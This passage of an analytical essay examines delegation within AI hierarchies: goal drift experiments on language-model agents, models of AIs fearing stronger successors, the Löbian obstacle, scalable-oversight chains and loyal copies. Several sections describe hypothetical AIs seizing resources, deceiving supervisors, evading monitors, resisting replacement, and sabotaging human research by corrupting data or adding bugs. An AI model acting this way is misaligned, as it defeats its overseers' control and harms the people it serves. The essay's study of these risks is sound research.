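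If the agent instead expects its later selves to give in no matter what it does today, waiting gains nothing beyond today's reward, so it takes the 10 and its expectation comes true. The same rewards can therefore produce either restraint or repeated failure. In *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control*, Ainslie (2012) acknowledges that his theory does not predict a unique choice from the incentives alone.

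Later selves also have less power than the partners in an ordinary repeated game. A cheated partner can punish the agent that cheated, but a later self cannot punish an earlier one. It can only respond by giving in too, which harms the selves that come after it. That prospect deters today's self only because today's self already cares somewhat about later rewards.

Ainslie also objects to models that apply a single drop in value to everything after today and exponential discounting from then on. Suppose the agent halves the value of all later rewards and takes off a further 25 percent for each day of delay. By waiting today, it loses about 4.4 in present value. If it faces the same choice every day forever, the gains from waiting on all the later days add up to less than 1.9. The agent would therefore never choose to wait, even if it treated today as a test case.

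Under hyperbolic discounting, which Ainslie favors, value falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly. If the agent divides each reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives, waiting today loses the agent 2.5 in value, and a series of eight daily choices is enough to make restraint worthwhile. The gains from further choices add up without limit, so a long enough series can outweigh any temptation smaller than the reward for waiting. An agent's ability to control itself without a planner may therefore depend on how much it values the distant future.

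In *Willpower and Personal Rules*, Bénabou and Tirole (2004) suggest that one lapse might lead to another because people remember their past motives imperfectly. People therefore judge their willpower by what they did, and they take a lapse as evidence that they will fail again. An AI with a full record of its reasons would have less need to judge itself by its actions, but a record of its own lapses could still influence it.

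### Can the whole and its parts both be agents?

Thaler and Shefrin give the planner and the doers different roles from the start. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, has argued in an online forum for a theory of hierarchical agency that would cover composite agents, such as a company and its employees, without needing to assign different roles in advance. He thinks AI safety lacks a good mathematical theory of such systems, and compares the situation to the study of conflict and cooperation before game theory.

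Kulveit wants the whole and its parts to be mathematical objects of the same kind, which would rule out a theory that treated employees as agents but their company as a contract. He also wants the theory to represent intentions at both levels, including one level's intentions about the other, such as a company's wish for more loyal employees. He sees some promise in active inference, a theory from neuroscience that describes perception and action in terms of beliefs at every level.

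A composite agent need not be more powerful than its parts. Kulveit's example is a university's tea appreciation society, which has some agency but not much. A composite agent therefore differs from a chain of command. The top AI in the hierarchy of 111 agents is one of the parts, and its goals may not be the ones that best predict what the whole hierarchy does.

Another forum contributor sketched a simple model of this kind, in which a choice counts as intentional if some combination of beliefs and goals would make it better than every other option. Two agents can each choose heads, choose tails or flip a coin, and both flip. Either agent's choice to flip can be intentional. For example, an agent may want to match the other but believe that the other will predict and avoid any definite choice, so flipping gives it the best chance of matching.

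The pair has no such intention. Flipping two coins produces each of the four results a quarter of the time, and the pair could do at least as well by picking its favorite result, whatever that is. If both agents make definite choices, the pair can have an intention too. The same definition therefore applies to the parts and the whole but can give different answers for them, which is roughly what Kulveit asks for. The contributor calls the model extremely simplistic, and the model does not show how the whole could influence its parts.

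A critic in the same forum doubts that this approach is useful. The critic thinks "agents" poorly describes the parts of a human mind, and that the idea is more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. The parts of an advanced AI system might also have different abilities and tendencies without having goals. The critic also suspects that what matters most is whether the agents at the top have the right goals, and that people usually understand complex systems with a mixture of tools rather than a single formal theory.

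Kulveit expects the first AIs with general human-level ability to be made of parts in much the same way as a human mind. He replies that being the whole has nothing to do with being in charge, so studying the agents at the top would not settle the question. He defends the mathematics by arguing that further training may change an AI's understanding of a word such as "honesty", while a formal definition of how its values should develop would be more stable.

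This reply explains why a theory would be valuable if minds are composite, but gives little evidence that they are. A stronger argument would show that treating the parts as agents predicts something that simpler descriptions do not. Thaler and Shefrin's model correctly predicts that people will pay to restrict their own choices, which a single agent with consistent preferences would not do. But Strotz explained the same behavior by how people discount the future, without separate parts. The critic's doubt is reasonable for AI systems, and neither side offers a test that would resolve it.

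### Which AI systems have a self-control problem?

A long-running AI agent has a later self that could abandon its plan, unlike a chatbot that answers one question and stops. Software calls a language model hundreds of times, each time giving it the original instructions and a record of what has happened so far, known as the context. The instructions act as the planner, and each call acts as a doer that chooses the next step. Even a doer that isn't impatient could depart from the plan by following a suggestion it has just read or by copying its own earlier behavior.

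Researchers use the term "goal drift" for an agent's gradual departure from its original goal. Some of this drift is closer to forgetting than to weak self-control. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes between cases where the goal is missing from later contexts and cases where it is still there but the agent loses track of which object the goal concerns. An agent has a self-control problem in the narrower sense only if it still knows its goal and acts against it. Drift can also be hard to tell from a sensible response to new information, and *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that evaluators still have no accepted criterion for telling them apart.

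Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested four language models as managers of a simulated investment fund. They instructed each agent either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 trading quarters, the agent received news stories and emails favoring the opposite goal. They ran 20 versions of each test and scored drift as the drop in the share of the budget invested according to the original goal, compared with its level without pressure. A fall from 80 to 60 percent, for example, gave a score of 0.2.

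When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Telling the agents to pursue only that goal and ignore the other significantly reduced drift in every case. This instruction resembles the simple rules without exceptions that a planner uses.

The experimenters also told agents to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. After the switch back, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no wrong investments in 240 runs and only occasionally failed to sell old holdings. GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Across models, agents failed to sell old stocks more often than they bought new ones of the wrong kind.

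To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking period with meaningless text of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents drift more because they copy the pattern of their earlier behavior than because of their distance from the instructions. But most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

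Newer models did better in a similar test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift over 30 quarters in any model except GPT-4o mini. They then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted and had them continue it for ten more quarters. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5, when allowed to reason before acting, usually identified the right goal but had difficulty pursuing it.

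That last result comes closest to a human failure of self-control, but it could also reflect poor skill at rearranging a portfolio. In a related test where the goal changed, several models invested new money correctly but kept old stocks they should have sold. Most models recovered much better in a simulated emergency room, where they only had to put patients in order, so the effect depends considerably on the task.

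*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents on 12 tasks in a row, with ten runs in each condition. In one condition, the agent had instructions to save time by skipping a security check, but the code contained comments in favor of security. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini violated its instructions in every run, while the other two models rarely did. GPT-5 mini followed its instructions much more consistently when they favored security and the comments favored speed.

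GPT-5 mini behaved as though it had one set of preferences from training and another from its instructions. But it is unclear which should count as the planner, because many principals would be glad if an agent refused to weaken security. By the ninth task, the agent had also read more of the comments, so the rise in violations cannot be attributed to time alone.

Agents can also stop too early without any pressure. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to collect a set number of valid items from software projects. The agents completed many tasks that required 50 items, but succeeded in only three of nine attempts per condition when they needed 100. An outside program that counts the valid items can correct this fairly easily, because it does not rely on the agent's claim to have finished.

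More recent evidence from ordinary work is encouraging. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had agents build computer games from scratch, which took hours and about a thousand model calls. They sampled actions from each quarter of a run and had a language model judge whether those actions still served the task. It judged that between 96 and 100 percent did for GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3. On the largest tasks, Kimi K3's lowest score came in the first quarter of the run, not the last.

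GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence to its initial plan fell from 100 to 91.4 percent near the end of large tasks, mostly because it was doing additional work approved after it had made the plan. The judging model could have missed subtle drift, and nobody was trying to persuade these agents to do something else. Still, the results suggest that goal drift need not grow with the length of a task, and that a good agent can control itself over a long run.

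Drift could still limit a hierarchy if agents pass it on to one another. Suppose work passes through a chain of 100 agents, and each has a 1 percent chance of starting to drift. If every later agent copies the drift, the chance that the last one is drifting is about 63 percent. If each agent that inherits drift has a 50 percent chance of correcting it, that chance levels off at about 2 percent, even in longer chains. How much drift limits the hierarchy therefore depends much more on whether agents correct inherited drift than on how rarely it begins.

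A principal can make correction more likely by using a separate supervisor. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an AI trained to detect and correct another agent's drift as it works. A principal could also give each new agent a short summary instead of the full record, so that it has less bad behavior to copy. But Chen (2026) found in *Governance Decay* that summaries can omit standing rules that agents had previously obeyed. So the principal would do better to pass on the goal and the rules word for word and summarize only the work.

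## Trusting a subordinate stronger than oneself

People often delegate to someone more capable than themselves. A patient cannot judge a surgeon's technique, but other surgeons can, and a court can punish negligence. An AI at the top of a hierarchy might also want subordinates more capable than itself, but it may have nobody else to judge their work or punish misconduct. A much stronger subordinate could deceive its supervisor, outwit an auditor, or seize the computing time that its principal had threatened to withhold. If AIs always refused to take that risk, none would choose a subordinate stronger than itself.

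### The recursive control problem

The control problem is that people who build a very capable AI may be unable to stop it from harming their interests. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) argues that an AI would face the same problem with any stronger AI it created. Gans uses the example of an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2003 to show how even a trivial goal could lead a powerful AI to take every resource on Earth.

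Gans places this AI in a "jungle economy", a model by Piccione and Rubinstein in which agents take resources by force instead of trading. An agent can take everything that weaker agents hold and loses nothing by doing so, and weaker agents cannot combine against a stronger one. If five people have strengths of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each holds 10 units of resources, an AI of strength 3.5 can take 30 units and an AI of strength 6 can take all 50.

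The AI starts with no strength and must use resources to gain it. It continues as long as the next step gains more resources than it uses. If each of the five steps lets it take another 10 units and none uses more than 9, it ends up stronger than everyone and takes everything. If the steps instead use 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16 units, it stops after the third.

An agent that switches on a new AI has a control problem, by Gans's definition, if three conditions hold:

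- The new AI's interests differ from the creator's.
- It wants more resources than the creator and everyone weaker hold between them.
- It is stronger than the creator.

The creator then loses everything it has. The second condition is less convincing than the other two, because an AI that wants very little could still take that little from its creator first. But none of the conditions requires the creator to be human.

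Gans also assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialized goals, because specialists do better than generalists. He further assumes that gaining strength requires a specialist in gaining strength.

Under these assumptions, suppose the paper-clip AI has acquired 10 units of resources through trade and is considering whether to create a power-seeking AI. The new AI would want only to become stronger, so it would use everything it could reach for that, including its creator's 10 units. Requiring it to hand over whatever it doesn't need would not help, because it could use everything. The paper-clip AI would then make no paper clips, so it decides not to create the power-seeking AI.

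The paper-clip AI has no such reason to refuse to create a research AI that looks for ways to make paper clips from wood. The research AI has no strength of its own, so the paper-clip AI can always withhold resources from it. The research AI would also refuse to create a power-seeking AI, for the same reason as its creator. Gans concludes that the paper-clip AI stays weak, gets its resources only by trading, and leaves people no worse off.

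One objection Gans considers is that an AI might be better than people at specifying goals, and could tell its power-seeking subordinate to collect resources, hand them over and stop. He replies that the subordinate would keep collecting, because it could never be certain it had enough and could not undo being switched off. This reply is weaker if the subordinate stops once it is, say, 95 percent sure it has enough.

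The other objection is more serious. If an AI could grow stronger without creating a separate agent or changing its original goal, it would have nobody to fear and could take everything after all. Gans says his paper cannot settle whether this is possible.

Gans's argument limits how strong each subordinate can be, but not how many there are. Their number matters if they can combine, which the jungle economy rules out. If strengths add up and each subordinate has a fifth of the top AI's strength, any six of them together are stronger than it. By his reasoning, the top AI should then stop at five unless it can prevent collusion. But loyal subordinates could help restrain a disloyal one. With twenty loyal subordinates of this strength, the top AI could safely employ one that is four times as strong as itself.

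### Why a copied goal can create a rival

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, considers Gans's model highly debatable because it assumes that AIs improve only through power-seeking specialists and cannot solve alignment, which he defines as getting a more capable AI to pursue its creator's goals. His own argument has three premises: an AI has reason to fear an improved AI, it will probably see the danger before it can solve alignment, and AIs could jointly refrain from self-improvement. The argument requires only that an AI act as though it were afraid.

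One objection to the first premise is that an AI could copy its own goal into the new AI, whereas people cannot write their goals down precisely. Salib answers that the copy might be a rival. If the first AI values only the paper clips that it makes itself, a copy of this goal makes the second AI value only the paper clips that the second AI makes, so the two AIs want different outcomes even though their goals match.

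Suppose there are 100 units of steel, from which the first AI can make 1,000 paper clips and the improved AI 2,000.

| Who gets the steel | First AI's result if it values only its own output | First AI's result if it values everyone's output |
|---|---|---|
| First AI | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Improved AI | 0 | 2,000 |

The same improvement ruins the first AI if their goals only match, and doubles its success if their goals are shared.

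Salib expects AIs to usually have goals about their own output, because training has to reward an AI for what it does. An AI rewarded whenever anyone in the world made a paper clip would learn very little. This is plausible, but an AI rewarded only for the paper clips it makes could still learn to want more paper clips, whoever makes them. If it trains alone, it makes every paper clip in its surroundings, so the rewards fit both goals equally well. Developers could also train AIs in teams and reward the team's output.

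Even a truly shared objective might not be enough, because an AI can learn a goal that differs from the one its training rewards, a problem researchers call goal misgeneralization. Salib describes an experiment in which an AI was rewarded for opening chests, each of which required a key. During training, there were always fewer keys than chests. When the experimenters later provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

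An AI rewarded for making paper clips might come to value bending metal. If it trained a successor on the same rewards, the successor might discover casting and come to value that instead. The successor would make more paper clips, but the first AI would see this as a failure. The first AI could not easily copy its real goal into the successor, because nobody knows how to read that goal from its weights.

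The same thing could happen to an AI that retrained itself, so Salib partly addresses a case that Gans left open. An AI could move to faster hardware instead of retraining. Salib considers this less risky for the AI, but it might have to build a chip factory, which people would probably notice. Thinking much faster could also change its priorities.

These arguments show that an AI has reason to fear creating a stronger one, but not that it should refuse to do so. Suppose an AI can make 10 tonnes of paper clips alone, 100 tonnes with the help of a loyal stronger AI, and none if the stronger AI turns on it. To maximize its average output, it should create the stronger AI whenever the chance of loyalty is above 10 percent. In Gans's model, the AI refuses because disloyalty is certain.

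An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon has even less to lose. If it would make only 1 tonne before then, a 1 percent chance that its own successor would be loyal is enough to justify building one. Salib says the threat of replacement gives AIs a reason to obstruct human research, but it gives them just as much reason to risk building a successor of their own.

### Whether an AI would see the danger in time

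Salib's second premise concerns the order in which an AI becomes able to improve itself, see the danger and solve alignment. An AI that can improve itself will do so until it sees the danger, then pause until it can solve alignment.

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Improve, see, align | Improves at first, then pauses |
| Improve, align, see | Improves without pausing |
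| See, improve, align | Pauses until it can solve alignment |
| See, align, improve | Solves both problems before improving |
| Align, see, improve | Improves as soon as it can |
| Align, improve, see | Improves as soon as it can |

Salib considers the third order by far the most likely, because he expects easier problems to be solved first. An AI can see the danger if it understands that it has goals and that a stronger AI might have different ones, but to improve itself it also needs expert knowledge of machine learning. Alignment should be harder still, since most ways of building a more capable AI would not produce an aligned one. The order of difficulty seems to be the same for humans, since most people can follow the argument about danger, few can advance the state of AI, and nobody has solved alignment.

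He also responds to the view that AIs will solve alignment before they can improve themselves. People can already improve AI, he argues, so if alignment were the easier problem, they should be close to solving it too. They could then make sure that the first self-improving AIs had goals safe for humans.

This ordering treats alignment as either solved or unsolved. An AI might be fairly good at aligning a successor only slightly stronger than itself, and so could improve in small steps. If each step had a 99 percent chance of preserving its goals, they would have about a 61 percent chance of surviving 50 steps. An AI willing to gamble might accept those odds long before it had solved alignment in general.

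From his argument, Salib predicts that progress should level off for a time when AIs reach roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". A 2026 report by the programmer Simon Willison points in the other direction. It quotes the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in which Anthropic describes the two models' abilities and risks. The quoted passage refers to the ability of recent models to "accelerate their own development".

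This is a company's claim about its own products, but it suggests that developers can use capable models to speed up AI research without the models stopping it. It does not refute Salib's conditional claim, because people still decide what to build, and he warned that they might push ahead regardless. But it shows that his prediction depends heavily on AIs having lasting goals of their own and the power to act on them. An AI manager that simply does its assigned work might help build or direct a stronger subordinate without considering what it could lose.

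### Holding back together

Each AI might prefer not to improve itself but do so anyway for fear that another will. Salib suggests in a footnote that the situation may be a stag hunt instead of a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, each player does best by cooperating as long as everyone else does too.

Suppose each AI gets a payoff of 3 if all of them hold back. An AI that improves itself gets 2 if it is the only one and 1 if others do the same, while an AI that holds back when another improves gets nothing. Holding back is the better choice if the chance that all the others hold back is above 50 percent. With ten others acting independently, each must be about 93 percent likely to hold back, and with a hundred others, each must be over 99 percent likely.

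If an AI could keep control of its improved version, improving itself while the other AI refrained might give it a payoff of 5 instead of 2, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. The third premise therefore depends on the first, because joint restraint is stable only if an improved AI is dangerous to its creator.

Salib thinks AIs could coordinate better than people because they might read each other's code, or predict each other if they are copies. He also expects the first AIs capable of improving themselves to be few in number. The earlier discussion of program equilibrium gives reasons to doubt that AIs could learn much from each other's code, so their small number may be the stronger reason to expect them to coordinate well. But this advantage disappears as more such AIs are built.

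People would keep building stronger AIs unless something stopped them. Salib suggests that AIs could do so by corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code or damaging their hardware. But an AI that did this would already be outside its principals' control, so people could take only limited comfort from its own reluctance to build stronger AIs.

### What an agent can prove about its successor

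An AI would not need to gamble if it could prove that a stronger AI was safe, but this is difficult because it cannot predict what the stronger AI will do. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose creators could not foresee its moves. They could still conclude from the way it searched through possible games that it was trying to win. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares ask how an agent can reason reliably in this way about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent.

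Researchers first studied agents that act only on proofs. LessWrong's *tiling agents* describes an agent that creates a similar or slightly better version of itself, which then does the same. When all these agents share the same axioms, an agent can trust its successors if it can prove that whatever they conclude will be true.

Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to create a successor that follows the same rule. It can easily prove that the successor will do only what T proves to be safe. To approve the successor in advance, it must also prove that whatever T proves to be safe really is safe. Löb's theorem, which also lets two DupocBots cooperate, is an obstacle to this second proof.

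In symbols, if T proves □φ → φ ("if φ is provable in T, then φ is true"), T also proves φ. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, sets out a proof with these main steps:

1. Assume that T proves □φ → φ. Construct a sentence ψ that means "if this sentence is provable, then φ is true". So ψ is equivalent to □ψ → φ.
2. If ψ is provable, then □ψ → φ is provable too. T can also prove □ψ, because it can verify that a proof of ψ exists. Together these give a proof of φ, so □ψ → □φ.
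3. By the assumption, □φ → φ. Combined with step 2, this gives □ψ → φ.
4. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T has now proved ψ. That makes □ψ true, and step 3 then gives φ.

Now let φ be the statement that some dangerous plan is safe. If T could prove "if T proves this plan safe, then it is safe", T would also prove that the plan is safe. A system that could prove this conditional for every plan would therefore approve every plan, however dangerous. As a result, a proof-based agent cannot give general approval in advance to a successor that reasons with the same axioms, even if the successor is safe. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

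The agent could instead check each proof as the successor produces it. It would then not need to rely on a general statement about T, because it would have proved for itself that the particular action is safe. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, similarly proposes that a program should be able to modify itself only if each modification comes with a proof. This may work well for occasional changes to software, but a principal that had to check every decision would have delegated very little.

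The agent could also give its successor weaker axioms. If we add to T the axiom that T's proofs are reliable, the larger system can prove that T is reliable, but it can't prove its own reliability. An agent that starts with five such additions, each stating that the system before it is reliable, can approve a chain of five successors. This limits the number of layers, but the limit hardly matters in practice because the agent could start with a thousand additions. A successor with weaker axioms can still be faster and better at almost every practical task.

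*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains why a simpler remedy, letting the agent act on a proof that a safety proof exists, is not enough. An agent might prove that a plan is either safe or provably safe. Either would justify going ahead, but the agent may be unable to prove either one separately, so its rule still doesn't let it act. Ahrenbach instead proposes two logics with weaker axioms, arguing that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become contradictory when agents can reason about their own beliefs.

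An agent probably should not insist on proof. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that any proof about the outside world depends on assumptions about how likely different observations are and whether the agent's memory is reliable. If those assumptions are arbitrary, the proof is no more reliable than a statistical estimate.

Löb's theorem is not an obstacle for agents that reason with probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit this observation to Stuart Armstrong and give some first positive results. They define trust as follows: one agent trusts another if, given the chance to modify the other agent, it would not prefer to do so. They study agents that use updateless decision theory, which means choosing the action they would have committed to before learning what situation they were in.

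If only its outward behavior affects the result, such an agent never prefers to modify itself when it chooses its whole plan at once. This is easy to prove, but we learn little about trust from it because the agent has no later decisions to rely on. In a more realistic version, the agent decides one situation at a time and knows only that its later decisions will follow the same rule.

Demski and colleagues prove that this agent has no reason to modify itself either, but they call their results sketches and need much stronger assumptions. They assume, for example, that a modification can change only one later choice and that the agent does not underestimate how good its best later choice will be. They compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

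The Löbian obstacle therefore limits only agents that refuse to act without proof. Today's AI systems are not built that way, and an AI manager could accept a 99 percent chance that its subordinate is safe. But the results so far mainly cover when an agent can trust its own later decisions, not how an agent could establish that a stronger AI with separately learned goals is loyal.

### Agents more capable than their principals

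Principal-agent theory already covers one advantage of a stronger agent, knowing more than its principal. In the earlier example, where a job is allotted 15 hours of computing time, a more capable agent that needs only one hour can keep the other 14. The principal loses those hours, but the job still gets done, and a principal that foresees the loss can decide not to delegate. The principal can also have several AIs compete for the job, which reduces the loss if they do not collude.

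The theory covers much less about agents that reason better than their principals. Contributors to an online forum searched the literature and consulted specialists, but found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Economists have usually had little reason to study this case because they are more often interested in capable firms dealing with less capable workers or customers.

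Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes an AI whose task is to make the oceans less acidic. It finds a chemical reaction that does this quickly but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. A principal unaware of this reaction might reward the AI for an action that kills everyone. An economist could easily model this, but the disaster would follow from the assumption that the principal had overlooked the reaction. The model could not show how likely such an oversight is.

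Finally, the theory normally assumes that someone can enforce the contract. In Gans's jungle economy nobody can, and he argues that the only sure protection against a powerful agent is to take away its freedom to act. His conclusion goes further than the theory requires, because a stronger agent may still gain from keeping an agreement.

Suppose a subordinate can either seize 50 units once or earn 1 unit per round by cooperating. If each round counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, cooperation is worth 100 units, so cooperating is better. If each round counts only 0.97 times as much, cooperation is worth about 33 units, so seizing is better. The forum contributors doubt that repeated dealings would restrain a very powerful AI, since it could replace its principal's contribution with copies of itself. That is a good reason for doubt when the subordinate is far stronger than its principal,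 but not when it is only moderately stronger.

### Oversight through a chain

A weak principal might oversee a much stronger AI by checking an AI slightly stronger than itself, then using that AI to check a slightly stronger one, and so on. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often such a chain would succeed.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" tests language models in four games in which an overseer tries to detect or stop an opponent. Each model is rated once as an overseer and once as an opponent, based on the results of many pairings. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. The paper then estimates how both ratings change with a model's general ability, as measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models.

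Engels and colleagues used these estimates to calculate the chance of success for chains of different lengths, counting a chain as successful only if every step succeeded. The table gives the results for the best length when the final AI is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the secret killer among them | 13.5% |
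| Debate | A judge picks the correct side after two AIs argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector detects a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

A chain of overseers, each checking a more capable system, is useful if overseeing is easier than evading oversight. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point Elo advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, and each further point of general ability adds one point to either side's rating. The overseer then has a 50 percent chance of successfully checking an opponent 400 points more capable. If the gap is split into two independent steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76 percent of the time, and both succeed 58 percent of the time. Without the initial advantage, the direct check succeeds 9 percent of the time and the two-step chain only 6 percent.

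A judge who guessed would be right half the time in Debate, so the result there is less encouraging than it looks. The success rates also fall further as the final AI becomes stronger. Engels and colleagues tested single steps and calculated the rest, so the estimates leave out any tendency for a mistake at one step to make a mistake at the next more likely. The opponents had also been instructed to deceive, and an AI with its own reasons to deceive might behave differently. Even if the estimates are roughly right, a principal that could not recover from a single failure would need far better odds.

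## Copies and shared goals

An AI that doesn't trust stronger subordinates can delegate to copies of itself instead. A copy is as capable as the original, has had the same training, and needs only a computer to run on. If all the copies want the same outcome, many of the limits described so far disappear, because bribes, broken promises and idling depend on agents wanting something different from the layer above.

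### A firm without conflicts of interest

Large companies benefit from economies of scale, but the cost of coordinating people grows faster than their number and eventually limits a company's size. Dai (2019) argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability at most tasks, would remove much of this cost. A company of AIs all serving one person would have no conflicts of interest between principals and agents, so it could grow much larger. The argument comes from a short forum post and the discussion below it.

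Copies of one AI have the same values, or at least much more similar values than two people do. Dai therefore expects them to tell each other the truth, which is the main reason they would need less effort to coordinate.

Suppose one division of a company makes a part for 2, and three other divisions could each use one. The part is worth 10 to the first, 7 to the second and 4 to the third, but the maker doesn't know which division has which value and has to charge them all the same price. If it wants the largest profit for itself, it will charge 7 and sell two parts. The third division goes without, although the part is worth more to it than it costs to make. If all the divisions care only about the company's total profit, each will truthfully report what the part is worth to it. All three then get one, and the total gain rises from 13 to 15.

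This honesty would also prevent most of the losses described earlier. Agents would not hide spare computing time or bribe supervisors to conceal it, and managers would have no selfish reason to break their promises. Misunderstandings could still build up from layer to layer, as Williamson expected.

Nick Bostrom had made much the same argument in his book *Superintelligence*, adding that an AI made of loyal parts would have no disgruntled employees for a rival to bribe. Dai went further, arguing that monopolies in different industries could merge and charge each other efficient prices, until a single AGI ran the whole economy. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, replied that laws could prevent such mergers and that communication would still take substantial resources. Dai answered that countries that allowed the mergers would grow faster and gain military power, but admitted that many intellectuals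 had also once expected, on theoretical grounds, that Soviet central planning would outperform markets.

According to Dai, Drexler's separate specialized systems would still have conflicts of interest, so competition would favor a single AGI. Drexler wants AIs to have different histories and opposed goals so that they are less likely to collude against people. If Dai is right, these differences would also make the AIs less efficient as members of one organization.

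### Copies that accept deletion

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considered emulations, software that imitates a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's work. He argued that competition would favor superorganisms, which he defined as groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

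People work much better when they are rested and interested than when they are tired or bored. A superorganism could save an emulation at its best moment, start a copy whenever a short task came up, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity several times for tasks that take less than an hour. The superorganism could also try different teaching methods on thousands of copies, keep the best performers and delete the rest. An emulation that cared about its own survival would try to escape.

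Deleting copies would also keep the group loyal. Copies of a tested emulation start with the same motives, but these might change as the copies have different experiences. If each copy agrees to be deleted and replaced after a limited time, its motives have little time to change.

Shulman gives several reasons why emulations might accept being deleted and replaced by an earlier copy. Some people think survival consists in psychological continuity, so being replaced by last night's copy would be no worse than forgetting an evening. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that someone survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought the person dies. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier accepts the risk of death. Few emulations would need to think this way at first,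 because those that did could be copied without limit, and their higher productivity would let them outbid the others for computing power.

Members that accept deletion are also harder to deter. Shulman describes a war in which the attacker destroys its enemy but loses 90 percent of its own population to retaliation. Individuals who care about their own survival would consider this a disaster, but a superorganism could replace its losses with new copies.

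In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that these advantages would produce very large organizations. Species and human organizations often enforce loyalty in small groups but achieve much less of it in large ones. He thinks that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains from coordination at little cost. For example, an emulation could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its computer.

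Hanson also argues that copies have to adapt to their jobs, and that what they learn may be hard to merge into a single mind. A superorganism that keeps restarting one version would lose these adaptations, and the version that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. He accepts that workers copied from the same trained emulation would coordinate a little better, but only enough to make organizations somewhat larger.

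Dai thinks AGI would largely escape this problem, because its copies could specialize and probably keep the same values. Human emulations differ in their values from the start, so giving each job to the most suitable person creates conflicts of interest. But Dai's reply assumes that an AI can learn a new job without changing its values, which Hanson doubts is possible for large minds in general.

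### Preserving a goal for a very long time

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman extended the argument to institutions in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). Human institutions change their goals as their members die and their successors interpret the founding documents differently. A digital institution could store an AI that understood the original goals, keep copies of it in many places, and consult it whenever the meaning of those goals was unclear. They argue that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions or even trillions of years, unless something outside it disrupted it.

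The protection comes from comparing the copies and replacing any that have changed. Suppose an institution keeps five copies, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of becoming corrupted between two checks. The majority is wrong only if at least three are corrupted, which happens about once in 100,000 checks. With eleven copies, the majority is wrong about once in two billion checks. These numbers depend heavily on the failures being independent. An attack or design flaw that affects every copy could defeat the institution however many copies it has.

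### Two copies after a year

The case for hierarchies of copies depends on four conditions:

- The goal is shared, not just matching.
- Copying is accurate.
- Copies remain alike when they have different experiences.
- The principal can detect drift and reverse it.

Suppose an AI copies itself in January. For a year, the original buys computer chips while the copy looks for security flaws, and the two exchange no information.

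Accurate copying is the easiest condition to meet, because computers can copy files exactly and confirm that they match. An AI that copies its whole network doesn't have to know how its goal is stored. It loses this advantage if it trains a new model instead.

Accurate copying doesn't prevent conflict if the two agents' goals match but aren't shared, as with the rival paper-clip AIs. If the original wants "my project" to do well, the copy will want the same for its own project, and the two will compete for computing time.

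The weights of most current language models stay fixed while they work, so the two networks would still be identical in December. Everything they had learned would be in their notes and records. But notes and records can affect behavior considerably, as the experiments on inherited goal drift showed, and the original might have picked up bad habits from a year of hard bargaining. If the AIs also kept training on their work, their weights would change too, and it would be much harder to separate useful skills from changes in their goals.

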